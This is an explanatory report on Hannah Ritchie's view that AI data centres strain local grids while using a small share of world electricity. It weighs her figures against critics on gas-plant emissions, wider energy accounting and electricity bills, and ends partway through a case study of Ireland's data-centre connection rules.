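# Hannah Ritchie on data centres, local grid strain and global electricity use

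## Ritchie's case that AI's electricity problem is local rather than global

Data centres house the servers that run digital services, from email and streaming to artificial intelligence (AI). In 2025 they used about 1.5% of the world's electricity. In Ireland they used more than a fifth of the national supply, and in the US state of Virginia more than a quarter. People who disagree about whether AI's electricity demand is worrying often have different figures from this range in mind.

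Hannah Ritchie is a data scientist at the University of Oxford and deputy editor of Our World in Data, an online publication that explains global problems through statistics. Since 2024 she has argued that AI adds modestly to the world's electricity use but heavily to the load on a few grids, and that this local load is the real problem.

### Energy, power and peak demand

Ritchie's argument depends on the difference between power and energy. Power is the rate at which a customer draws electricity, measured in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, equal to 1,000 MW). Energy is power added up over time. A data centre that draws 100 MW for all 8,760 hours of a year uses 876 gigawatt-hours (GWh), or 0.876 terawatt-hours (TWh).

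A yearly world total in TWh doesn't show when or where people used the electricity. A grid has to produce electricity at almost the same moment as its customers use it, and its lines can carry only so much. The operator therefore builds for peak demand, the highest power that the grid must supply at any moment. For example, a factory that draws 1 MW all year uses 8.76 GWh, as does one that draws 4 MW for a quarter of the hours, but the second needs four times as much generating and line capacity. A data centre tends to draw power steadily, which makes good use of power plants over the year, but it also adds to the local grid's peak demand, which spare plants on another continent can't help meet.

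The Canadian province of Alberta shows how demand from data centres can be small globally but large locally. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that supplies most of the global figures in this debate, describes the case in its April 2026 report, *Key Questions on Energy and AI*. After the province's government set out to attract data centres, developers asked to connect 16 GW of them to the grid. Running at full capacity for a year, these would use about 140 TWh, less than 0.5% of the world's electricity generation. But 16 GW was more than Alberta's entire peak demand, and the grid operator imposed a temporary cap of 1.2 GW. Developers file many requests for projects that they never build, so the 16 GW was not a forecast, but the operator still had to respond to it.

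### The figures for 2025

Ritchie's fullest statement of the numbers is her July 2026 article for Our World in Data, *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026). She takes data-centre consumption from the IEA and world generation from Ember, an energy think tank. Data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, and the world generated about 31,800 TWh:

485 ÷ 31,800 = 1.5%

AI-focused data centres, built mainly to train or run AI models, used 155 TWh of the 485:

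155 ÷ 31,800 = 0.49%

She rounds the second result to 0.5%. She acknowledges that the boundary between AI-focused centres and the rest is blurred, since ordinary data centres run some AI too. Her totals include cooling and lighting as well as the servers, but exclude cryptocurrency mining and users' phones and laptops.

Dividing by generation slightly understates the data-centre share, because some electricity never reaches a customer. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* puts world consumption in 2025 at 28,600 TWh. That would make the share 1.7%, which doesn't affect Ritchie's argument.

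Geography matters much more. Data centres use 5% of electricity in the United States, where AI-focused ones probably use around 2%, and 1.6% in Europe, which is almost the same as the world's share. But Europe includes Ireland, where the figure is more than 20%, and the United States includes several states above 10% and Virginia at more than a quarter. Ireland's grid planners have to supply that share of the country's electricity to one industry, however low the European average is.

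### Why the load gathers, and what supplies it

Companies build data centres close together because of local demand for computing services, good digital and energy infrastructure, and tax incentives, according to the IEA. Existing hubs then attract more building. Nearly every project planned in Northern Virginia is inside or right beside the existing cluster, where the communications lines already run. The IEA defines a cluster as a group of data centres with at least 500 MW of designed capacity within a 100 km radius. About 60% of the world's data centre capacity is in clusters today, and the share would pass 70% if developers built everything they have announced.

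The largest AI sites have more freedom in where they are built, but 19 of the 21 that the IEA studied in the United States are within 65 km of the centre of a city of at least 100,000 people. *What the data centre and AI boom could mean*, an IEA commentary from October 2024, found that a large data centre's power demand is similar to that of an electric arc furnace steel mill. Steel mills, though, are less likely to be built close together.

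Ritchie also argues that data centres can be built faster than the infrastructure needed to power them. A developer can finish a data centre in one to two years. According to the IEA's 2026 report, a grid connection can take five to ten years in many places, a transformer two to three, and delivery of a gas turbine around five. A region can therefore run short of power even when the extra demand is trivial for the country as a whole.

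In an October 2025 interview with Yale Environment 360, which Mother Jones republished as *This Data Scientist Sees Progress in the Climate Change Fight*, Ritchie said that new power plants take time to build, so in the meantime "you just go for what is available", which is often a gas plant running below full capacity. Many gas plants run only when wind and solar power fall short, so they can run for more hours without new construction. A technology company may well have signed a contract for wind power elsewhere, but its servers use electricity from whatever mix of plants is supplying the local grid at that hour.

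This remedy has a limit that she does not spell out. An underused gas plant has spare *energy* over the year, but it is probably already running in the peak hour, when it has no spare *power*. A grid can therefore have a lot of idle gas capacity on an average day and still be unable to take on a large new customer without building new infrastructure.

Finally, Ritchie argues in the 2026 article that how companies generate electricity arguably matters more for the climate than how much of it data centres use, because the same query causes far more emissions on a mostly coal-powered grid than on one powered by nuclear or renewables. If haste pushes a grid towards gas, the local bottleneck partly determines how clean the electricity is, even while AI's total use worldwide stays small.

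Ritchie's best illustration of the whole argument is a nuclear reactor. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the output of Unit 1 at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, which its owner Constellation now plans to restart in 2027. A whole nuclear plant for one company sounds enormous. Ritchie, in *What's the impact of artificial intelligence on energy demand?*, an essay of November 2024, ran the numbers. In its prime the unit produced about 7.2 TWh a year. The United States generated 4,250 TWh and the world about 29,500 TWh:

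7.2 ÷ 4,250 = 0.17%, or about 0.2% of US generation

7.2 ÷ 29,500 = 0.02% of world generation

She called this "a rounding error", and as a share of the world's electrical energy it is. But the reactor's power capacity is about 835 MW, well above the 500 MW at which the IEA starts to call a group of data centres a cluster, so it could supply an entire cluster.

### How her emphasis moved

Ritchie noted the local strain from the start, but in 2024 it was not her main point. She read the IEA's projections of that autumn as diplomatic advice that everyone should "chill out a bit", and spent much of her November essay on reasons for calm. Towards the end, she asked why technology companies were looking for nuclear plants if their total demand was so modest. She answered that AI's demands are "very localised" and that companies can build data centres faster than anyone can build power plants.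 She put data centres' share of Ireland's electricity use at around 17%, although the IEA's commentary a month earlier had put it above 20%.

In August 2025, Ritchie raised the local problem as a caveat in *What's the carbon footprint of using ChatGPT or Gemini?* (Ritchie, 2025). She wrote that low figures for individual users did not make data centres as a whole harmless, and that managing the growth in load would be a challenge, particularly at a local level. By July 2026, she had put the concentration of demand in her subtitle. She called it the key challenge, and said the real test was whether grids could meet the surge while keeping emissions and local prices under control. Her argument had hardly changed in twenty months, but she now gave the warning more prominence and the reassurance less.

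Ritchie's advice to individuals is separate from her claim that AI's electricity problem is local, though readers often confuse the two. In *What's the carbon footprint of using ChatGPT?*, published in May 2025, she told ordinary users of text chatbots to stop worrying about their footprint, but said that AI's total energy demand is a problem. Google later estimated that a median text query to its Gemini model uses 0.24 watt-hours, while the average person in the European Union accounts for about 17,000 watt-hours of electricity a day. Some requests use much more, and the IEA estimates around 50 watt-hours for one to an AI agent that reasons through several steps. These per-request figures don't show whether a local grid can connect a new data centre.

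### Does "small" survive a doubling?

The global half of her case needs testing against two things, the uncertainty about today's consumption and the forecasts for 2030.

S&P Global, a data company whose figures the Energy Institute publishes in its yearly statistical review, estimates that data centres used 788 TWh in 2025, some 60% more than the IEA's figure of 485 TWh. Our World in Data compares the two series. S&P includes cryptocurrency mining, which probably uses 150 to 200 TWh a year, or about half to two-thirds of the 303 TWh gap. Ritchie says "almost two-thirds", which fits only the top of that range.

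The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in method. S&P starts from the installed capacity of data centres and assumes how heavily their operators use it, while the IEA tries to estimate the consumption of servers, cooling and other equipment more directly. The Electric Power Research Institute, an American research body that the IEA cites, found that the very large data centres it examined ran on average at 75% of their grid-connected capacity, and smaller shared ones at 57%. An analyst who applied the higher rate to a building that ran at the lower one would overstate its consumption by almost a third. Neither organisation publishes enough detail to settle the matter. But even if S&P is right, its estimate without the mining is roughly 590 to 640 TWh, or about 2% of world generation, which does not overturn Ritchie's claim about the present.

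Forecasts have risen since Ritchie's November 2024 essay, which relied on an IEA projection that data centres would add 223 TWh of demand between 2023 and 2030, about 3% of all growth in electricity use. Six months later the agency's central projection was far higher. The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025) reported a total of about 945 TWh by 2030, slightly more than Japan's entire consumption. That is 3% of the world's electricity, not 3% of its energy as the newspaper wrote; electricity is only about a fifth of energy use. The IEA's central figure for 2030 was 950 TWh in April 2026 and, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026), roughly 1,000 TWh in November 2026.

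| IEA projection published | Data-centre demand in 2030 | Implied average growth per year | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 223 TWh more than in 2023 | 32 TWh | Ritchie |
| April 2025 | 945 TWh | 88 TWh (from 415 TWh in 2024) | The Star |
| April 2026 | 950 TWh | 93 TWh (from 485 TWh in 2025) | IEA |
| November 2026 | about 1,000 TWh | 103 TWh (from 485 TWh in 2025) | Euronews |

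The October 2024 and November 2026 projections are the fairest to compare, because both come from the IEA's Stated Policies Scenario. Evans (2026) writes in *IEA*, an explainer for the climate publication Carbon Brief, that this scenario counts policies that governments have firmly developed, including some not yet in force. The implied pace of growth roughly tripled between the two editions. Ritchie's 2026 article uses the 945 TWh figure, which means 460 TWh of growth in five years, about twice the growth she had previously cited for seven years. Data centres' electricity use rose by around 70 TWh in 2025 alone, nearly a third of the increase in the 2024 projection for the whole period.

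Ritchie had warned that this might happen. Her 2024 essay pointed out that the IEA had badly underestimated solar power and electric cars, and said she did not want to paint AI's energy demand as a "nothingburger". The agency also appears to have overestimated demand in January 2024, when it thought that data centres and cryptocurrency together could double their electricity use between 2022 and 2026, from 460 TWh.

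One of Ritchie's reasons for calm, the efficiency gains of the 2010s, has held up less well than the others. Between 2010 and 2018, the computing done in data centres rose by more than 550% while their energy use rose by 6%, because chips and buildings became much more efficient. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Data centres' consumption still grew by 17% in 2025, and by 50% at AI-focused ones, as more people used AI and turned to heavier tasks such as video and long chains of reasoning. The nearly flat energy use of the 2010s is therefore no longer much of a guide, and Ritchie did say in 2024 that efficiency would not keep pace with demand.

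Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* reports the IEA's forecast that the world will consume 33,600 TWh in 2030. Data centres would account for 2.8% of that if they used 950 TWh, and 3.0% if they used 1,000 TWh. In the highest case in the IEA's 2025 report, data-centre use triples between 2024 and 2030 to about 1,250 TWh, which would still be less than 4%. The available projections therefore support Ritchie's claim that the share is relatively small and will stay so in the coming years, provided that one accepts a doubling as staying small.

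The IEA now expects data centres to account for slightly less than 10% of the increase in world electricity demand to 2030, compared with the 3% that Ritchie cited in 2024. More than nine-tenths of the increase will still come from elsewhere, including factories, electric vehicles and air conditioning. But utilities build new plants and lines to meet growth, and data centres are now a sizeable part of that growth.

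The range for 2030 is fairly narrow because server production is limited. The IEA bases its projections on server shipments, and a shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need may last until at least late 2027. Current memory production can support at most about 25 GW of new AI servers a year, roughly the pace that the central projection assumes. The constraint should ease after 2030, and the agency says consumption could then be higher than projected. Ritchie's claim about the "coming years" therefore cannot safely be extended past 2030.

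The extra demand will be unevenly spread in the meantime. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, reports that in November the IEA counted 93 large "AI factories", data centres designed specifically for AI, with a combined projected capacity of around 50 GW. That averages about 540 MW a site, and a single site of that size would qualify as a cluster under the IEA's definition.

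## The views that the global figure misleads and that local harm is overstated

Both parts of Ritchie's argument have critics. Some think data centres' small share of global electricity use hides a climate problem, because companies meet local power shortages with gas plants that will run for decades. Others think the local harm is overstated, since a large new customer can lower everyone else's bills.

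Most of the evidence for these views comes from permit counts, market data and price studies, which are relevant to Ritchie's claim but don't respond to it directly. Kolasi and Damiani do respond to her in one essay, *The Global Energy and Emissions Footprint of AI Diffusion* (July 2026). They call her analysis "simplistic" and put AI's share of world energy at more than five times her figure.

### New gas plants

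The climate argument starts from the mismatch in building times that Ritchie herself stresses. A developer facing a years-long wait for a grid connection can build a gas plant on site instead, and a utility short of power can order one too. Either plant eases the local shortage, but it adds to global emissions, and its owner will want to run it for decades to recover the cost.

In April 2026, WIRED added up the emissions in air permits for gas projects at 11 US data centre campuses linked to OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. The projects could emit more than 129 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, more than Morocco emitted in 2024 (Taft, 2026, *Gas-Fired Data Centers Could Emit More Greenhouse Gases Than Entire Nations*). The largest, Project Matador in the Texas panhandle, has a permit for 6 GW of gas power. Futurism puts its projected emissions at over 40 million tons a year.

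In a later, larger count, the Environmental Integrity Project, an American non-profit, found plans for at least 74 gas plants of 100 MW or more that would supply data centres directly. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the 32 in Texas alone could emit more than 287 million tons a year.

These totals are upper limits, because an air permit sets the most that a plant may emit. Actual emissions are usually lower, as Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used to build* points out. One reason on-site plants in particular would stay below the limit is that they need spare generators to cover breakdowns and sudden swings in load. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimates that developers must build 30% to 70% more capacity than the data centre demands, so the generators would run on average at no more than about 60% to 77% of their capacity.

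Developers may also drop many of the projects. Using satellite tracking, the IEA found land clearing or construction at only about a fifth of the on-site gas projects in the United States. The agency expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas to power data centres worldwide by 2030. Even at full capacity all year, 27 GW would generate 237 TWh. At 0.45 tonnes of CO2 per megawatt-hour, a mid-range rate for gas plants, that would emit about 107 million tonnes, less than WIRED's total for 11 campuses. Neither emissions figure includes methane leaks from wells and pipelines, which would raise both.

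Utilities are buying turbines as well. Orders for gas turbines, driven by US data centres, reached 51 GW in 2025 and another 18 GW in the first quarter of 2026, according to S&P Global's *Data center loads drive gas turbine orders to highest level since 2000* (2026). Through 2023, annual orders had stayed between zero and 11 GW. At that first quarter's pace, orders would total 72 GW in 2026, above the 66 GW of 2000. S&P Global expects gas to make up only about 80 GW of the more than 400 GW of new US capacity through 2030, though a gas plant can run for many more hours a year than a solar farm.

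The rush has made turbines expensive. Marshall (2026), in *Gas turbine costs to spike 195% from data center boom, report says*, reports that the research firm Wood Mackenzie expects them to cost $600 per kilowatt by the end of 2027, 195% more than in 2019. The turbines for a 1 GW plant would cost $600 million, up from roughly $200 million in 2019. This probably discourages some gas projects and makes solar power and batteries more attractive. But manufacturers sell turbines across borders, so a shortage that begins with data centres in Texas can raise the cost of a power plant in a country with hardly any data centres. Figures for data centres' own electricity use don't include that effect.

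### Data centres' share of world emissions

In its November 2026 outlook, the IEA projects that data centres' CO2 emissions will rise by 70% by 2030, according to Kitson's *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (2026). The agency expects their electricity use to roughly double in the same period, so it evidently expects emissions per unit of that electricity to fall by about a sixth.

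A percentage rise is hard to judge without a starting level. In April the IEA projected that data centres' emissions would double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035, about 2% of emissions from the electricity sector. That implies emissions of about 175 million tonnes today, which a 70% rise would increase to about 300 million in 2030. Kolasi puts the world's total greenhouse gas emissions at roughly 55 billion tonnes a year, with a range of 53 to 58 billion.

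| What is counted | Million tons a year | Share of world emissions | Based on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres' electricity today | about 175 | 0.3% | IEA |
| Data centres' electricity in 2030 | about 300 | 0.5% | IEA and Kitson |
| Gas projects for 11 US campuses, permitted maximum | 129 | 0.2% | Taft |
| 32 planned Texas gas plants, permitted maximum | 287 | 0.5% | The Texas Tribune |

American permits usually use short tons, which are about 9% lighter than tonnes, but that hardly changes the shares. The rows also overlap, so adding them would double-count.

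None of these shares is large. If all 11 of WIRED's campuses emitted their permitted maximum for 30 years, they would produce about 3.9 billion tons, less than the world now emits in a month. The better argument for concern is that if total emissions have to fall quickly, a source that grows by 70% in about five years forces deeper cuts elsewhere. Evans reports that the world's CO2 emissions may have peaked in 2025, yet the IEA still expects at least 2.4°C of warming this century. A gas plant that opens in 2028 could also still be running in the 2050s, long after the shortage that prompted it.

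The risk is clearest in Texas, where developers plan more than 80 GW of new gas plants, with roughly half of that capacity for data centres. An analyst who tracks the plants told Floodlight that the trend risked "locking in fossil fuel for the foreseeable future".

### A wider count of AI's energy

Kolasi and Damiani argue that Ritchie's figure leaves out too much. She puts AI at 0.1% to 0.2% of the world's energy, and they put it at 1.1%. They say an account of AI should include the factories, ships and mines behind it and the changes in behaviour that follow from its use, just as the water footprint of beef includes more than the water used at the restaurant.

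Both percentages refer to primary energy, the energy in fuels before a power plant turns them into electricity. Coal and gas plants lose more than half of it as heat. Kolasi assumes that fossil-fuel plants convert 36% of their fuel's energy into electricity and nuclear plants 33%, and counts renewable electricity at face value. With the world's average mix of plants, 1 TWh of electricity then takes 2.25 TWh of primary energy. Applied to the 155 TWh that AI-focused data centres used in 2025, the same factor gives:

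155 × 2.25 = 349 TWh

349 ÷ 168,000 = 0.2% of world energy

Without the conversion, the result is 0.1%, so the calculation reproduces Ritchie's range. Kolasi and Damiani's itemised total is about 1,890 TWh, which leaves a gap of about 1,540 TWh to explain.

| Item | Kolasi and Damiani's figure (TWh) | Added to Ritchie's 349 TWh | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre electricity for AI | 709 | 360 | 23% |
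| Chips, freight, materials, construction, networks and renewable-energy equipment | 364 | 364 | 24% |
| Industrial robots | 248 | 248 | 16% |
| Rebound effects | 568 | 568 | 37% |

Less than a quarter of the gap is a disagreement about data centres. This part arises because Kolasi and Damiani start from S&P Global's figure of 788 TWh, which includes cryptocurrency mining, and assign 40% of it to AI rather than about a third. They defend including mining because miners are converting their sites to AI, but they do not show that miners already use 40% of their electricity for AI.

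Kolasi and Damiani's most persuasive addition is the supply chain. Chips account for 120 TWh of it, and the energy used to make them belongs in AI's total, though Ritchie's figure excludes it. Some of the other estimates are generous. For instance, they assign 60% of the energy used to make all the steel in the world's data centres to 2026 alone. Even with their full supply-chain figure added to Ritchie's, AI's share is about 0.4%.

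Kolasi and Damiani include industrial robots because they define AI as any system that relies even partly on symbolic logic or neural networks. They treat all of the world's roughly 5 million industrial robots as "physical AI", so a welding arm that repeats one programmed movement counts in full, though few people who worry about the AI boom are thinking of such machines.

The largest item, rebound effects, is also the shakiest. A rebound occurs when a technology saves energy, the saving makes some activity cheaper, and people then do more of it. Kolasi and Damiani assume that AI saves ten times the energy it uses over five years, about 7,100 TWh, and that the rebound is 140% of the saving:

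7,100 × (1.4 − 1) = 2,840 TWh over five years, or 568 TWh a year

The result depends on the 140% figure. At 110%, the bottom of the range Kolasi and Damiani cite, the item shrinks to 142 TWh a year. At 800%, the top, it would be nearly 10,000 TWh, or 6% of all the energy the world uses. At 90%, just below their range, it becomes a saving of 142 TWh. An item that varies this much, and can even change sign, can't support a precise total, and Kolasi and Damiani themselves call their results a first-order approximation.

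Critics of the global figure are probably right that AI's indirect effects could outweigh the electricity it uses. The IEA estimates that economic growth from AI could raise world energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035, while known uses of AI could save about 3% of final energy consumption if companies adopted them widely. These effects work in opposite directions, and either could exceed AI's direct use. Ritchie's figure covers only the electricity data centres take from the grid, which is what matters to someone planning a power line.

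### When a new customer lowers bills

The opposite view concerns her local half. Much of a utility's cost is fixed, because it has to pay for poles, wires and power plants however much electricity it sells. Suppose that its costs are $1 billion a year and it sells 10 TWh, at an average of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data centre then buys another 1 TWh. If serving it costs the utility $60 million, the average falls:

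$1,060 million ÷ 11 TWh = 9.6 cents

If the utility has to build new plants and lines, and the extra cost is $150 million, the average rises:

$1,150 million ÷ 11 TWh = 10.5 cents

New load therefore lowers the average price only when it costs less to serve than the existing average.

Growing demand for electricity apparently helped hold down American prices from 2019 to 2024. States where demand grew faster generally had smaller price increases in those years, or even falling prices after inflation. This Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory finding is central to *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, a Columbia University review by Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Guevara (2026) that was partly funded by Google's charitable arm, Google.org. They explain that utilities were spending mainly on replacing and strengthening old networks, which they would have done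 anyway, so growing sales spread the cost over more electricity.

Data centres did not cause the whole national increase in bills, and other causes were easier to identify. Wildfire costs add about 4 cents per kilowatt-hour in California, and repairs after the winter storms of 2024 cost a typical household customer of Central Maine Power about $20 a month.

The finding is weaker evidence about the next few years than it first appears. Data centre developers look for cheap, plentiful power, so low prices may be as much a cause of the added load as a result of it. National electricity use also grew slowly, by only 6% between 2019 and 2025, so utilities could often serve new customers with equipment they already had. In 2021 utilities forecast that peak demand would grow by 24 GW over five years. By 2024 the forecast was 166 GW, with data centres responsible for about 90 GW. Turbines have also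 become far more expensive, which makes the second of the two sums above more likely.

The benefit of load growth also varied between classes of customer. Household rates rose by 27% from 2019 to 2024, against 19% for commercial and industrial customers, and in 2025 household prices rose more than twice as fast as inflation. Rivera Rivota and colleagues attribute this to a mixture of regional causes rather than to load growth alone. But inflation-adjusted average prices rose in Virginia and Texas, two states with many data centres where prices had previously been falling. Prices in PJM's capacity market had also risen more than tenfold.

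The review cites one study that found data centres in California, Oregon, Virginia and Mississippi either had no effect on other customers' rates or paid more than they cost to serve. A typical 100 MW centre produced a surplus of about $3.4 million in 2025, or only 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour if it ran at full power all year. A modest error in deciding which customers made a new power line necessary could wipe that out. The same study estimated that each gigawatt of new data centres would cut household bills at PG&E, a Californian utility, by 1% to 2%. PG&E has requests for 10 GW, but multiplying the saving by ten assumes that the tenth gigawatt would be as cheap to serve as the first, which is doubtful once the spare capacity has gone.

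Critics of the utilities doubt that the surplus is real. A utility earns a regulated return on what it builds, which gives it a reason to build too much. It can describe a new transmission line as a reliability upgrade and charge everyone for it, even when data centres created the need. Some data centres buy power under confidential contracts, so outsiders can't check whether they cover their costs. If AI demand is lower than expected, customers may keep paying for plants that last 40 to 50 years. A falling average price therefore doesn't prove that households gained, although these points don't show that a given data centre raises bills.

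State averages can hide local effects too. The Columbia review reports that wholesale prices near data centres were up to 20% higher than in places more than 150 miles away, probably in part because of congested transmission lines. A state's average price could fall while buyers near a cluster paid more. Ritchie warns that large totals conceal this kind of difference.

### Flexible demand

Data centres could avoid some of these costs by using less power when the grid is busiest. Grid operators call this flexible demand, and it works because the highest peaks are short. For example, a grid might be able to supply 10 GW, while its existing customers use 9.6 GW for 50 hours a year and less than 9 GW the rest of the time. A new 1 GW data centre would push the peak to 10.6 GW. The operator could build another 0.6 GW of supply, or the data centre could use 0.6 GW less during those 50 hours. It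 would give up 30 GWh, about 0.3% of its yearly electricity.

An operator can cut its draw from the grid by slowing or pausing the training of an AI model, moving work to another site or switching to batteries. Training is easier to interrupt than a service whose users are waiting for answers. The IEA thinks that data centres could hold 20 to 25 GW of batteries by 2030. They need storage anyway, because the load of AI servers can swing by more than half their rated capacity within a second. The agency recommends offering faster grid connections to developers who agree to be flexible. Developers would probably lose less money from idle chips than from waiting a year for a connection.

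However, batteries run down within hours, and a cold spell can last for days. A data centre may then turn to backup generators that burn diesel or gas, which relieves the grid but still produces emissions. Flexibility also does little to reduce yearly electricity use. In the example, the data centre still uses 99.7% of the electricity it would otherwise have used, and if the spare capacity on that grid is mostly gas, the gas plants run for more hours. Flexible demand is therefore a good answer to Ritchie's worry about peak demand, but it does little to answer the climate critics.

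### Where the three views part

The disagreement over timing is about how much spare capacity grids have. Ritchie worries that data centres will grow faster than new supply. Those who are optimistic about bills can point to studies, cited by Rivera Rivota and colleagues, that find room for around 260 GW of extra load through efficiency, better use of existing lines and the grid connections of closed power plants. But those measures would have to be available in the right places, since a spare connection in Ohio doesn't help California. On-site gas may not be much faster either, because there is a queue for turbines.

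The optimists' case on bills depends on regulators charging data centres for the costs they cause. Oregon now requires utilities to charge data centres a different rate from other industries, and other states are considering similar rules. It can be hard to prove that a particular line or plant serves one customer, so even a well-designed rate can be disputed.

The climate critics care most about what kind of electricity supply gets built, which differs by region. According to Kitson, the IEA expects that by 2030 gas will provide around 60% of data centres' electricity in the United States, and coal nearly half of the supply to AI data centres in China. In the European Union, it expects renewables to meet about 70% of data centres' needs. Ritchie shares the critics' concern about the source of the electricity. She differs from them mainly over whether data centres' small share of global electricity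 use is reassuring while American developers are ordering gas plants that may run until the 2050s.

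## Whether Ireland's grid can carry its data centres without more gas

Ireland has had a heavy data centre load for longer than most countries, and it still relies on gas when the wind drops. Its experience is therefore relevant to all three views. Its data centres used 7,663 GWh in 2025, according to the Central Statistics Office (CSO). That was 23% of the country's metered electricity, up from 5% in 2015, and more than the 18% used by urban households. Data centre use rose 10% from 2024, while use by all other customers combined rose 2%.

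On a world scale the same electricity almost disappears, as Ritchie's argument would predict:

7.66 ÷ 31,800 = 0.02% of world generation

Ireland accounts for only about 0.1% of the world's electricity use, but for 1.6% of the electricity that data centres use worldwide.

Data centres also dominate the growth that Irish planners have to meet. National consumption rose by 1,083 GWh in 2025, and data centres took 690 GWh of it:

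690 ÷ 1,083 = 64%

Data centres account for a smaller share of the growth in Ireland's electricity demand than they used to. The Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), Ireland's energy regulator, put their share at 85% for 2015 to 2023 in its *Review of Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2025). Other customers' demand barely changed in those years but has since begun to rise.

Data centres' share of yearly electricity use overstates their share of the national peak, because they draw power steadily while households use the most on winter evenings. In *Friends of the Earth is suing Ireland’s energy regulator*, Friends of the Earth Ireland cites an official figure of 6,024 MW for Ireland's record peak, on 8 January 2025. Data centres drew an average of 843 MW in the first three months of that year, about 14% of the peak. This gives some support to the view that the strain is exaggerated,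 though the national peak is a poor guide to strain on the lines around Dublin.

### How much of the load is AI

Most of Ireland's data centre load predates the AI boom. Data centres already used 18% of the country's electricity in 2022, and ChatGPT was released only at the end of November that year.

| Year | Data centres' use (GWh) | Growth on the year before | Share of metered electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
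| 2021 | 4,012 | 32% | 14% |
| 2022 | 5,273 | 31% | 18% |
| 2023 | 6,339 | 20% | 21% |
| 2024 | 6,973 | 10% | 22% |
| 2025 | 7,663 | 10% | 23% |

The CSO does not separate AI from other computing. It has to identify data centres by searching for operators' names and checking which businesses the largest electricity customers are in. Data centres' consumption has grown by 2,390 GWh since 2022. If AI caused all of that growth, it would account for 31% of data centres' electricity use and 7% of the country's. AI's share could be higher only if operators had also switched older capacity to AI.

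Growth in data centres' electricity consumption slowed in Ireland just as AI took off elsewhere. In 2025 consumption rose by 10% in Ireland and 17% worldwide. Ireland is therefore good evidence of how a concentration of data centres affects a small grid, but weaker evidence about AI.

### Forecasts that ran ahead of the meters

In January 2024 the IEA forecast that data centres would use 32% of Ireland's electricity in 2026. Their share will almost certainly be well below that. If other customers' demand grows by 2% again, data centres would have to use about 12,200 GWh to reach 32%, a rise of 59% in one year. At last year's growth rate, their share would be about 25%.

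The grid operator, EirGrid, has also overestimated data centre demand. It projected 9.4 TWh for 2025, 23% more than the CSO later recorded, although the two may not count exactly the same sites. EirGrid expects 14.6 TWh in 2034, or 31% of national demand, according to the CRU. Reaching that from the 7.66 TWh metered in 2025 would take growth of about 7% a year, slower than in 2024 or 2025, so the projection looks plausible despite the earlier overestimate. It also covers only demand that data centres have already contracted for.

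### The halt around Dublin

About 97% of Ireland's data centres are in Dublin, and they use roughly half of the metered electricity in Dublin and neighbouring Meath, according to *Re-balancing the Digital Bargain*, an analysis of the regulator's policy by the law firm Philip Lee. The Irish Times reported in *Environmental groups seek High Court review of fossil-fuel allowances for data centres* (2026) that supply in the two counties barely meets existing demand.

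In 2021 Ireland's energy regulator, the CRU, directed grid operators on how to handle data centres' applications. This effectively halted new connections around Dublin, and the trade body Digital Infrastructure Ireland called it a "four-year de facto moratorium" in the Irish Examiner's *Data centres must get at least 80% of their energy from renewables*. Data centres' consumption still nearly doubled between 2021 and 2025, presumably because companies with existing contracts kept adding servers, so a halt on new connections can take years to affect demand.

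Hannah Daly, professor of sustainable energy at University College Cork and a former IEA analyst, says data centres have sometimes taken the capacity of local substations that companies built for new housing. In *The Cloud vs the Climate*, a Cities 1.5 podcast interview, she says developers then delayed or cancelled homes, and she blames a system that serves customers in the order they arrive. This harm would not appear on household electricity bills, and its scale is unclear because Daly doesn't say how many homes were affected.

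Building data centres outside Dublin avoids the city's power lines but doesn't settle the climate objection. An American company chose County Mayo, in the west, because of the constraints around Dublin. The project lost its planning permission in September 2026 over climate concerns, according to The Irish Times' *Data centre opposed by author Sally Rooney has planning overturned* (2026).

### The rules of December 2025

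In December 2025, the CRU replaced the 2021 direction with a policy that lets new data centres connect if they bring their own generating capacity and pay for new renewable power. The obligations depend on a centre's maximum import capacity, the most power it may draw from the grid. Engineers measure this in megavolt-amperes (MVA), and 1 MVA is close to 1 MW for a data centre. Arthur Cox's *New Connection Policy for Data Centres in Ireland* (2025), another law firm's briefing, sets out the thresholds.

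| Maximum import capacity | Generation or storage required | 80% renewables rule |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 MVA | None | Does not apply |
| 1 MVA to just under 10 MVA | The centre's own unit, able to cover its full import capacity | Applies |
| 10 MVA or more | Dispatchable plant or storage, on site or electrically close, with its own meter and grid connection | Applies |

The plant must match the data centre's import capacity after "de-rating", a discount for the chance that the plant will be unavailable when the grid needs it. If the grid operator counted a gas plant at 85% of its nominal size, a 100 MW data centre would need about 118 MW of plant. A battery that runs down in a few hours generally gets a much lower rating. The rules allow storage but probably favour gas for large sites.

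The rule concerns generating capacity, although the Irish Times' *Environmental groups granted leave to challenge data centre policy* (2026) described it as a duty to supply as much electricity as the centre consumes. The plant has to take part in the wholesale market, but it may run all year or only when supply is tightest. Ireland could therefore build more gas plants while burning less gas, if it had enough wind and solar power to keep them idle for most of the year. The government's climate plan takes this approach, with a target of up to 80% renewable electricity by 2030 alongside at least 2 GW of new flexible gas plant.

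The renewables rule does concern energy. A data centre must match at least 80% of its annual demand with additional renewable generation in the Republic of Ireland, and projects that have had state support contracts don't count. It has six years from the day it first draws power. Of the 876 GWh that a 100 MW centre uses in a year at full power, the rule covers 701 GWh. Wind farms that averaged 30% of their maximum output would need about 267 MW of capacity to produce that:

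701,000 MWh ÷ (8,760 hours × 0.30) = 267 MW

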